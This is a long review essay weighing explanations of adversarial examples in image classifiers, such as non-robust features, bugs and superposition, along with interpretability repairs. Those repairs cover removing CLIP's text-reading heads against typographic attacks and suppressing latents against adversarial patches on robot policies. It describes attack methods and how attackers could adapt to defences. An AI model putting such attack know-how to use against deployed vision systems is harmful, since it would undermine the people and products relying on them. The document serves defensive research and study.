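Eric Wallace objected that the new network might be copying the first one, since networks can also learn from images that another network has mislabelled without any attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that copying works only if the copied features are useful on clean images, which is their hypothesis. This is a good answer to the charge that the perturbations are meaningless, but it doesn't settle whether the useful information is a pattern in the images or a product of how the first network represents them.

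Ilyas and colleagues also made a "robustified" training set by altering images until they contained mainly the features an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under an L-infinity attack of 3/255, their network classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255, it classified 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Changing the data alone therefore improves robustness, but much less than adversarial training does. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, even though its training images were meant to exclude them.

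### Bugs in a single network

A network could also be sensitive to something that predicts nothing. Suppose the texture in the example is 0 in every natural image, but training happens to leave a weight of 100 on it. The same attack works, but it might not transfer, because another network may have a different weight there. A new network trained on the attacked images would learn nothing useful about clean ones, because the texture is always 0 in them.

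Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to construct attacks of this kind. He trained ten additional networks $f_i$ from different seeds and looked for a perturbed image $x'$ that lowers

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The term with $f$ pushes the attacked network towards the target class $t$. The sum keeps the other ten on the correct class $y$. He then tested the attacks on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-target experiment:

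| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fooled the original network | Fooled a new network | Clean accuracy after mislabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% don't establish Nakkiran's claim that these adversarial examples have no features. His attack also makes the ten other networks more confident in the correct class, so it may add faint patterns typical of that class. In the mislabelled training set, those patterns would predict the wrong answer, just as the visible content does. Crawford and colleagues' version with random targets avoids this problem, because the original class then has little relation to the new label. Their network scored 11.3%, close to guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary attacks.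 This result is much better evidence that the part of the perturbation that fools the network contains nothing useful.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to exploit. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand L-infinity changes of 0.9, but a ResNet18 trained until it fitted nearly every label failed after changes of 0.01. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

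Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant to claim only that fixing bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples, not that adversarial examples can't be bugs, and a footnote in the 2019 paper says the same. They add that non-transferring attacks support their explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, and the original attacks most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images. Nakkiran's attacks fit this trend because they don't transfer and models don't learn from the images they produce.

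One part of the reply is weaker. Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on fixed-target attacks rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible content, but Nakkiran found the reverse in an L-infinity replication. The new network gave the answer predicted by the faint patterns on 23.7% of clean images and the one predicted by the visible content on 40.4%.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. In the example where the texture is always 0, the function $x_1 + 100x_2$ equals the shape on every natural image, but a small attack reverses it. The definition therefore counts it as a useful non-robust feature, though it is plainly a bug. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their experiments support a more specific claim than the definition expresses. Unlike the definition, training on mislabelled images distinguishes such bugs from genuine non-robust features.

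### How many ordinary attacks are bugs?

Nakkiran's attacks needed an extra term in the loss, which might suggest that bugs are rare in practice. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary PGD finds them. For each attacked network they trained four more from different seeds, and measured how far the attack changed the average prediction of those four. They divided this by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks barely register the change, and a score of 1 means that they respond as if to an image of another class. This table gives the percentage of successful attacks with scores below 0.1, for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10:

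| L-infinity budget | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 39.6 | 16.2 | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5 |

Against the standard network, bugs were common at small budgets and almost absent at 8/255. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, so with a larger budget it also makes changes that other networks respond to. The near absence of bugs at 8/255 therefore doesn't show that larger budgets remove them. Studies that attack with 8/255 may find mostly weaknesses shared between networks, even when a smaller change that exploits a weakness specific to the attacked network would have fooled it.

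Sharpness-aware training, which perturbs the weights instead of the pixels during training, lowered the share of bugs. But the smallest L2 change that altered the features shared across networks averaged 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses, because sharpness-aware training affects only the bugs. That is plausible, but this training might also make networks from different seeds more alike, which would raise the score without removing any bugs.

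The score measures whether an attack transfers, but not why. If separately trained networks arrange their features in the same way, attacks that exploit interference will also transfer, so the score can't distinguish them from attacks on non-robust features.

### Linearity, geometry and low rank

The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how many tiny changes can add up, but Stevinson and colleagues point out that the vulnerability also depends on which directions the network is sensitive to. The robustified dataset supports this, because ordinary training on it gives the same architecture considerable robustness at 3/255. The architecture's near-linear behaviour therefore can't be the whole explanation.

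Accounts based on decision boundaries describe the surface in image space where a network's answer changes. Stevinson and colleagues cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that this surface curves little near the data, so the smallest successful perturbation runs almost straight towards it. This description applies to every small attack, regardless of why the boundary is so close to the image.

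Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that adversarial vulnerability results from high-dimensional geometry. They define a class's region as all the inputs, including noise, that a network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, samples from such a region varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog must be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as this explanation predicts.

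This correlation may be partly circular. To sample a region, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident, which is itself an attack. If a small change is enough, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise they started from, and the estimated dimension is high because the network is easy to attack. With CLIP, the region for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the regions for real descriptions.

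Their toy calculation also does not explain why adversarial perturbations can be so small. When the region is an ellipsoid, raising its dimension from low to full reduces the expected squared distance from a random image from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7, whereas an L-infinity attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of at most 1.7.

One explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to low-rank weight matrices, which use few independent directions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether compression helps or harms robustness, and cites work that attributes vulnerability to high condition numbers. A layer's condition number is the ratio of its strongest to its weakest amplification. If a layer multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, an attacker's perturbation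 along the first changes the layer's output 100 times as much as an equal perturbation along the second.

Low rank alone does not necessarily make a network fragile. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a method that compresses networks while controlling how much they amplify input perturbations. Under the strongest L2 attack in one test, a network compressed by about 95% with this method classified 84.8% of images correctly, compared with 76.0% for one compressed without that control and 33.2% for the original. But the attacks were designed against the original network, and attacks transferred to other networks are usually weaker, so the comparison between the two compressed networks is fairer.

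### Which predictions separate the accounts?

Low-rank accounts make few predictions beyond the effect of amplification. The other accounts lead us to expect the following:

| Account | Transfer between networks | Look of the perturbation | Cost of adversarial training | Training on mislabelled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Yes, if both learn the same patterns | Noise to people, but typical of the target class | Loses useful signals | Works |
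| Bugs | Rare | Nothing typical of the target | None is necessary | Fails |
| Linearity | Yes, if the weights are similar | Follows the weights | No clear prediction | Works if the weights follow useful patterns |
| High-dimensional geometry | No clear prediction | Noise | No clear prediction | No reason to work |
| Superposition | Yes, if features have the same arrangement | Many unrelated features, so noise | Fewer features fit | Works if the arrangement is shared |

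The existence of adversarial examples doesn't favor any of these accounts, since researchers devised them all to explain it. The noisy look of the perturbations is almost as little help in choosing between them. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, from 94.1% to 87.8% in Crawford and colleagues' networks, but the loss of useful signals and the loss of capacity can each explain the drop. Someone who attributes adversarial examples to bugs can also explain it, by saying that any strong restriction on training lowers accuracy somewhat.

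Gorton and Lewis list six phenomena: the existence of adversarial examples, their noisy look, transfer, the difficulty of adversarial training, the clearer features of robust networks, and the mislabelled-training result. They think superposition can explain every adversarial phenomenon they know of. They may be right, but non-robust features also explain all six. For example, if the fragile patterns are the ones people can't recognise, a network that stops using them will have clearer features. The six phenomena are therefore a reason to take superposition seriously, but not to prefer it to non-robust features.

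Mislabelled training is the most informative item because bugs and high-dimensional geometry give no reason to expect it to work. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". In the two-unit layer described earlier, features B and C together produce the same vector as feature A. Suppose an attacker adds B and C to images, and a new network learns to label those images A. If the new network arranges its features as the first did, a clean image of A produces the same vector as B and C together, so the network labels it correctly. If it has a third unit and represents A separately, it has learned only to label B with C as A, and there is no reason to expect it to recognise A itself.

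Superposition therefore implies that training on such attacks should stop working when the new network is wide enough to keep the features apart. The non-robust features explanation does not imply this. Researchers could test the implication in toy networks, but they would have to restrict the attacker to B and C, because an ordinary attack would also raise A slightly.

The toy experiments that favour superposition have a rival explanation, which is that networks with more superposition usually represent more features and so give an attacker more to exploit, even if interference has no effect. The drop in vulnerability for antipodal pairs counts partly against this explanation. Critics have also questioned features per dimension as a measure of superposition, because in many ReLU networks enlarging a layer's weights can raise it without changing any classification. This objection doesn't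 apply to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, whose weights can't be rescaled freely because the same weights encode and decode.

Another objection is that Huang and colleagues (2022) found deep, narrow networks to be less fragile than shallow, wide ones of the same size. If narrow layers crowd features together, the deep, narrow networks should be more fragile. However, this result counts against the superposition explanation only if the narrow networks are more crowded. Two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition.

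### Can several accounts be true together?

Suppose the network adds the shape and faint texture from the earlier image into a single hidden unit, $h = x_1 + 100x_2$. The same error then has three correct explanations. In the data, the texture predicts the label but is easy to reverse. The decision boundary is only 0.02 away along the texture. In the representation, the two features share one dimension and interfere.

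The explanations differ on what would prevent the vulnerability. If the texture no longer predicted the label, giving it a large weight would no longer reduce the training loss. A second hidden unit would remove the superposition, but the output could still add $100x_2$ to the score, and doing so would still reduce the loss. Superposition is therefore present in this example but does not cause the vulnerability. It is the cause in the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, because the data contain no misleading pattern and enough extra dimensions can remove the errors.

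The disagreement is partly about what "feature" means. Stevinson and colleagues say that one feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network represents it. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image, so a change in how the network computes it produces a different feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also makes the distinction between robust and non-robust features less sharp, because it proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

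Elimadi identifies the features that adversarial training drops as the non-robust ones, which connects the data with the representation. If so, less superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the ones the network kept, but this is weak evidence. A dropped feature's direction has a length below 0.01, so scaling it up to length 1 before measuring interference mostly magnifies the small values that remain after training.

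None of these 2026 studies varies the data and the overlap between features separately in one image classifier. The artificial patterns proposed earlier for testing superposition would allow this. Researchers could make the patterns faint or strong, give them overlapping or nearly perpendicular directions, and compare the four resulting networks. If faint patterns were equally easy to attack whether or not their directions overlapped, the data would explain the vulnerability. If strong patterns also became fragile when their directions overlapped, interference would be causing vulnerability that non-robust features can't explain.

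## Can an explanation predict new failures and repair known ones?

An explanation of one kind of attack on one network can make much narrower predictions than a general explanation such as superposition. If a unit responds to a certain object, pasting that object into other images should cause a specific error. If an attack works through a few components, removing them should stop it.

### Pasting an object into an image

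An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of unit activations that commonly occur in a network, with a visualisation of each. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses one to explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change a classifier's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark". Presumably the red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums. Adding a baseball is a better test than adding a shark, because few people would expect the error without looking inside the network.

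In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used logical formulas to describe what units respond to. A formula might be "water and not blue", for example. Many units in image classifiers fitted an abstract but coherent concept, while others detected several unrelated things. A formula suggests which object to paste into an image, and Mu and Andreas report that users can make simple "copy-paste" adversarial examples this way, with predictable effects.

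La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that these formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. If a pasted object activates the unit only moderately, the formula may not apply. Their method groups a unit's activations into ranges and looks for a formula for each range.

*One Thing to Fool them All* (2021) starts from attacks instead of units. It optimises patches that look like recognisable objects, then uses them to design attacks that paste one natural image into another. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a scene as jeans with 98% confidence. Adding a printed patch of an owl changed the label to loggerhead turtle, with 93% confidence.

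A striking example is weak evidence without a control. Suppose pasting a baseball into 50 whale photographs makes the model classify 15 of them as sharks. If 20 other objects of the same size, pasted in the same place, have that effect on 12 photographs on average, the baseball is only slightly more effective than an arbitrary object. If none of the others changes more than two, the prediction has passed a serious test. The researcher also has to report how many objects the atlas suggested and how many of those failed to change the classification.

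Even with this control, the experiment tests only the link between the baseball and the class "shark". Because the baseball changes the activations of many units, a researcher would still have to patch a particular unit to show that it is responsible.

### Units that respond to a thing and its name

The case that researchers have followed furthest began with an observation about ordinary images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described units in CLIP that respond to different forms of the same concept, including its written name. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, unit 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". This suggested that writing on an image could activate the unit and override the object in CLIP's classification. As predicted, CLIP classified a dog with dollar signs over it as a piggy bank.

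This prediction is impressive because it led from the behaviour of one unit to a whole class of attacks that need no optimisation. It is weaker as evidence about unit 1330, because dollar signs also activate other units, and CLIP might call the dog a piggy bank even if unit 1330 stayed at its value for the clean image. The unit's behaviour suggested that CLIP confuses written words with the things they name, but finding out how the word affects the output took further work.

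### Removing the heads that carry text

*Dyslexify* first traced which layers add information about the object and the written word to CLIP's class token, which summarises the image. Linear classifiers trained on the class token identified the object slightly more accurately after each layer. Their accuracy on the written word stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network.

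To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches contained it. For each head they computed

$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)},$$

where $A_t(x)$ is the attention the class token pays to patch $t$ of image $x$. A head scores high if most of its attention to patches falls on text. They then went down the ranking and set each head's contribution to the class token to zero, keeping the change if it improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on clean images would have fallen by a full percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

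The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 ImageNet classes, before and after the repair, for five sizes of CLIP. The blurring column is for a simple alternative that detects text and blurs it. The last column gives the drop, in points, on a separate word-reading test.

| Model | Heads removed | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, text blurred | Loss in reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 30.5 |
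| L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 30.3 |
| H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 12.2 |
| G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 13.7 |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 20.4 |

Removing eight attention heads undid 60% to 73% of the damage to accuracy, while blurring the added text undid 79% to 90%. Full recovery may be impossible because the text hides part of the picture. For the smallest model, removing the heads worked nearly as well as blurring. For model G, it fell 11 points short of blurring, so some of the text's influence probably reaches the class token by another route.

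The researchers had chosen the heads using printed fonts, but removing them also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs, most of which show objects with handwritten notes. In a CLIP model for skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%, although the researchers had selected those heads on a different dataset. On another dataset, text lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and removing heads raised it only to 24.4%.

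All this is good evidence that the heads are necessary for much of the effect, but the evidence that they are sufficient is less direct. In the selected heads, the researchers set the class token's attention to itself to a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to sum to $1-\alpha$. Attacks became weaker as they raised $\alpha$ and stronger as they lowered it. But every image in this experiment contained text, so the effect may also have depended on other components. A direct test would insert the heads' outputs from a labelled photograph into a run on the same photograph without the label.

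The highest-scoring head in the smallest model also attended strongly to patches in some ordinary photographs that turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. This incidental finding supports describing these heads as text heads, because it shows that the head was not just responding to something peculiar about the artificial labels.

### Would other heads have done as well?

*Dyslexify* does not compare its heads with randomly chosen ones. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, but for heads they selected differently. They trained a sparse dictionary on the outputs of each head in the last fifth of the network, then found the images that most activated each latent. These images look alike when the latent responds to an object, but may have little in common besides text when it responds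 to text. The researchers therefore selected heads whose latents had dissimilar top images, and stopped the class token from attending to patches through those heads.

For each model they also drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads from the same late layers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Attacked, selected heads | Attacked, random mean | Attacked, best random set | Clean, selected heads | Clean, random mean |
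|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

The selected heads beat all 20 random sets in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. They also did far less harm to performance on clean images. This is the best evidence for specificity in any of these cases.

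Some of the random sets of heads recovered more than 16 points, perhaps because they happened to include text heads. Another possible reason is that removing almost any late head removes more information about the written word than about the object, since information about the object builds up gradually while information about the word appears late. In H/14, the average random set recovered 7.9 points, a third of what the selected heads recovered, so a researcher who had tested only one set of heads could easily have credited them with too much.

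Liu and colleagues also tested what the heads respond to. They added a strip to the edge of each image, ranked the heads by how strongly their latents depended on it, and compared this ranking with how much accuracy they recovered by suppressing each head alone. In H/14, the rank correlation was 0.35 for real words and 0.39 for scrambled letters, but at most 0.18 for strips without writing. So these heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it spells anything. In the smaller B/16, the correlation was about 0.55 for a solid or blank strip, almost the same as the 0.57 for real words. The heads in B/16 seem to respond to borders in general, so "text head" may be too specific a name for them.

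This leaves a gap in the explanation, because a typographic attack makes CLIP output the particular word on the label, and a head that only detected the presence of writing couldn't cause that. The interchange intervention described earlier, which copies the written word from one image's run into another's, would test whether the selected heads carry the word's identity.

The results also depend on the network and the procedure. When Liu and colleagues reran *Dyslexify*, the largest model reached 55.6% accuracy on one set of sticky-note photographs, compared with the 68.3% that *Dyslexify* reports. They used less data to select the heads and a different evaluation protocol, so the lower figure is not a strict failure to replicate.

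The effects were much weaker in larger systems that connect a vision encoder to a language model. In Gemma 3, removing random heads from the same layers worked about as well as removing the selected ones, except on the hardest questions, where removing the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. In InternVL3.5, removing the selected heads changed almost nothing. Such systems often pass the patch tokens directly to the language model, and *Dyslexify* warns that text can then bypass the class token.

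### Suppressing latents instead of heads

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, repaired the same failure with an SAE. In the last layer of a small CLIP model, they selected the latents that were, on average, more active on images with added text than on the same images without it. To catch latents that this comparison had missed, they added others whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a selected latent. They then set the resulting 495 latents, out of 49,152, to zero.

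Accuracy on three collections of typographic attacks rose from 54% to 79%, from 66% to 72%, and from 63% to 67%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The last collection has only 110 images, so its gain amounts to four or five more correct classifications.

The latents are therefore necessary for part of the effect, at least in the first collection. But Joseph and colleagues chose them because they were active when text was present, so some of the 495 may contribute nothing to the error. For typographic attacks, they mainly compared their method with another defence, which does not show how much 495 random latents of similar activity would have recovered.

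The researchers also strengthened individual latents. Of 12,000 latents in the last layer, 1,322 had a substantial and fairly focused effect on CLIP's output, and about 100 could direct almost all the probability to one concept, such as "dragon". This shows that a single latent can be enough to produce an answer, but only at a strength the researchers chose to maximize its effect. The test does not show whether written words strengthen the same latents enough to cause errors.

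The other defence, Defense-Prefix, adds a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text encoder. It leaves the vision transformer unchanged, yet reached 83%, 73% and 66% accuracy on the same three collections. A repair can therefore succeed without changing the components that carry the attack. Using both defences raised accuracy on the first collection to 88%, so they probably correct partly different errors.

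### A patch that disrupts a robot

Adversarial patches are a harder case because the attacker optimises the pattern, which need not resemble anything recognisable. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied them in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. The tests ran in a closed loop, where every movement changed the next camera image, so one bad movement can spoil the rest of the task even if the patch disappears.

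The researchers trained an SAE on runs without patches. They then switched a patch on and off during ten further runs and selected the latent whose activation followed the patch most consistently. A separate linear classifier, or probe, learned to detect the patch from an earlier layer. When it did, the defence subtracted part of the latent's contribution:

$$h' = h - \lambda\, z_j\, w_j.$$

Here $z_j$ is the latent's activation, $w_j$ is its direction, and $\lambda$ was between 0.2 and 0.3 in the main tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks that one model, π0.5, completed. The two columns on the right show results without the probe, with the latent suppressed either all the time or exactly when the patch is visible.

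| Patch | No defence | Probe and suppression | Always suppressed | Suppressed when visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 54.6 | 35.2 | – |
| Optimised, appears 3 times | 46.8 | 49.2 | 9.4 | 52.2 |
| Optimised, appears 10 times | 26.0 | 32.4 | 16.2 | 29.2 |
| Optimised, always visible | 12.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Gripper picture, appears 3 times | 30.4 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Gripper picture, appears 10 times | 4.4 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 31.8 |

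The gains against the optimised patch were small. Each main figure comes from 500 runs, so the difference between two has a standard error of about three points if the runs are independent. The gain of 6.4 points is probably real, but the gain of 2.4 could easily be chance. With ten appearances, the probe did better than perfect knowledge of when the patch was visible, which is hard to explain except by chance or some benefit from false alarms. In the second model, SmolVLA, the defence raised success by only 1.0 and 1.4 points, and lowered it by 4.8 points when there was no patch.

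The row for the always-visible patch is evidence against the latent as an explanation. If most of the attack's effect went through the latent, suppressing it should have raised success there too, but success fell. However, suppression also lowered success by 19 points on runs without a patch, and this harm may have outweighed any benefit. Replacing the latent's value with its clean value would be a fairer test because it would preserve the latent's normal activity.

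As a control, Horiba and colleagues also tried random latents. The selected latent gave a higher success rate than these, but some of them also improved on having no defence. The selected latent's effect is therefore somewhat specific, though the experiment can't show how much of the attack passes through it. The probe flagged every frame with a patch of random noise but hardly any with a white or black patch, so it may be detecting noisy texture rather than anything particular to the attack.

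### What a successful repair leaves open

Setting a head to zero removes everything it sends to the class token. Suppose a head carries information about anything that stands out near the edge of an image, including text. Removing it would stop many typographic attacks and might barely reduce accuracy on photographs with the object in the middle. These results would look the same if the head carried only text. The small drop in clean accuracy in *Dyslexify* rules out that object recognition depends on the removed pathway, but tasks the researchers didn't test might still depend on it.

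The loss in word reading fits the explanation, since removing text heads should make reading harder. The sizes of the losses are harder to interpret. Model L lost 30 points and model H lost 12, yet the repair protected them about equally well. Perhaps the larger model has other heads that can read but have less influence on which object it reports.

Different repairs can also produce the same result. In the ten-class network described earlier, Flovik compared SAE-guided weight edits with two alternatives: a small weight edit based on a single example, and adding a direction to the activations while the network runs. Both suppressed the chosen class about as well as the SAE-guided edits. Liu and colleagues similarly found that ranking CLIP's heads by a simple gradient measure, which uses no dictionary, predicted the effect of suppressing each head at least as well as their text-based score.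 The success of these repairs therefore doesn't show that the dictionaries describe the network correctly.

A researcher can learn more from a repair by comparing it with patching. If a head matters only because it carries the written word, patching in its output from the unlabelled photograph should work as well as removing the head. If removal works much better, it probably affects something the explanation leaves out.

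### Attacks adapted to the repair

An attacker who knows about a repair can adjust the attack, which makes for a harder test of both the repair and the explanation behind it. If an adjusted typographic attack still succeeds after the text heads are removed, the word must reach the output by another route, and the heads are necessary only for the original attack.

None of the repairs to CLIP has clearly passed such a test. *Dyslexify* acknowledges that testing adapted attacks is standard practice, but argues that it isn't feasible here because attackers can't use gradients to choose the written text. This argument is weak because an attacker can try many versions of a label and keep those that work, and attacks that use only a network's outputs are common elsewhere. *Dyslexify* also warns that knowing which heads matter could help someone make typographic attacks stronger, which suggests that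 adapted attacks are possible.

Liu and colleagues state this limit more directly. They describe their method as a fixed defence against a fixed family of attacks, and they name several kinds of writing that their attention heads might miss but did not test these. A version of their defence that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced the average drop in accuracy on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points. This version needs its own test, because an attacker might evade it by keeping the head's output below the threshold.

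Horiba and colleagues optimised their patch against the undefended robot policy and left unseen attacks to future work. Their defence depends on both the probe and the latent, so a patch that avoided either one could defeat it. A failure of the probe would provide no evidence about the latent. A patch that disrupted the robot as badly as before without activating the latent would be more useful for testing the explanation, because it would show that the attack doesn't need the latent.

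### Why visible objects are easier to explain than noise

Attacks that use written labels are easier to study than imperceptible noise. The label occupies a known part of the image, so *Dyslexify* could measure how much of a head's attention fell on it. That score is useless for an L-infinity perturbation, which usually covers every patch. Text also occurs in ordinary photographs, so researchers could find units that respond to it before anyone attacked the network, and could check a head against watermarks that were already in the images.

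Controls are also easier to design for a written label than for noise. A researcher can change the word and keep the font, scramble the letters, or replace the label with a blank strip, and each change tests a different part of the explanation. With noise, a researcher can easily make a random perturbation of the same size, but changing one meaningful part of an effective perturbation while keeping the rest is much harder, because nobody knows what the meaningful parts are.

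The robot experiments fit this pattern. The picture of a gripper did more damage than the optimised patch, even though it was not optimised against the model. With ten appearances, the defence undid about 58% of the damage from the gripper picture and 23% of the damage from the optimised patch. The gripper picture may cause one simple error, such as the policy mislocating the robot's own gripper, while the optimised patch may exploit many small weaknesses at once. This comparison covers only one model, and the researchers trained a separate probe for the gripper picture, so the difference could have other causes.

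An attack's appearance can also be misleading. The owl patch looked like an owl to people, but the classifier classified the scene as a turtle. An explanation based on the patch's appearance would have predicted the wrong class.

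## What follows when the methods agree or disagree?

Researchers often defend an explanation by pointing out that two methods support it. If the photographs that most activate a latent show feathers, and an image optimised for the latent also looks feathery, the name "feather latent" seems safer than it would with only one of those results. But this agreement adds less support if both methods could have gone wrong for the same reason.

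An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher initially gives a 50% probability to the claim that the latent represents feathers. Each method suggests feathers 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the probability to 75%. If the methods err independently, two positive results raise it to

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.3^2} = 0.90.$$

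Now suppose that the methods share a flaw. In 20% of the cases where the claim is false, the flaw makes both suggest feathers. In the other 80%, each errs independently with a probability of 12.5%. Each method still has a false-positive rate of 30%, because $0.2 + 0.8\times0.125 = 0.3$, so testing either one alone would not reveal the flaw. But both now err together with probability $0.2 + 0.8\times0.125^2 \approx 0.21$, and two positive results give only

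$$\frac{0.81}{0.81+0.21} \approx 0.79.$$

Adding another method raised the probability by 4 points instead of 15. Further methods with the same flaw could never raise it above $1/(1+0.2)$, or 83%, however many agreed.

### Which errors do the methods share?

Feature visualisation and gradient attacks use much the same gradient-based search. If a visualisation of the ostrich class contains the same pattern as a successful attack towards "ostrich", the match may only reflect that shared search. Both methods also miss anything that doesn't show up in the gradient. An attack that uses only the network's outputs would be a more independent check.

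SAEs and visualisations of directions both rely on the assumption that features are directions. According to Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, this assumption leads researchers to expect a dictionary to have many more latents than dimensions, directions nearly at right angles, and few latents active at once. They argue that a dictionary can meet all these conditions without matching anything a person would recognise.

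The shared assumption can also produce false agreement. Suppose a network represents the orientation of a curve as a position on a circle in activation space. An SAE might cover the circle with eight latents, and the images optimised for those latents would clearly show curves in eight orientations. Both methods would then suggest eight features, although the network represents one continuous quantity.

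Even measures designed to assess the same thing can disagree. Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of SAE type, image encoder and dataset. In one measure, a language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what a latent responds to, and predicts its activation on other patches. The prediction score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. Another measure, the monosemanticity score, is based on the similarity among images that activate a latent. The combination with the best prediction score, 0.43, had the second-lowest monosemanticity score, and the one with the best monosemanticity score had a prediction score of only 0.16.

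They conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough. Their own measure has some support, because its scores correlated at 0.62 with those of human participants. But this comparison covered only 14 images and two latents, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Some of the SAEs may also have learned very little. For the simplest type, the reported overlap between dictionary directions was exactly 0.2111 for two different encoders on all three datasets, and about half the latents were active on a typical patch. We would expect both results if training had hardly moved the directions from a shared random starting point. Yet these SAEs had prediction scores of 0.15 to 0.35, well above those of most of the TopK SAEs. If their directions are close to random, a good prediction score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features.

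### Combining SAEs with images

GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) has well-studied units that respond to curves at certain orientations, but some orientations had no matching unit. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers and found latents that fill several of these gaps, as well as others that closely matched the known units.

Gorton checked latents with optimised images, with photographs from ten levels of activation and, for the curve latents, with synthetic curves of various orientations and radii. The synthetic curves are the most independent check because they don't depend on an optimiser or on which photographs the dataset contains. They give good evidence that the new latents respond to curves in the missing orientations. But they can't show whether the new latents are separate features or further pieces of one continuous representation,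 and none of the checks tests whether later layers use the latents. Gorton presents the results as examples and does not claim a general trend.

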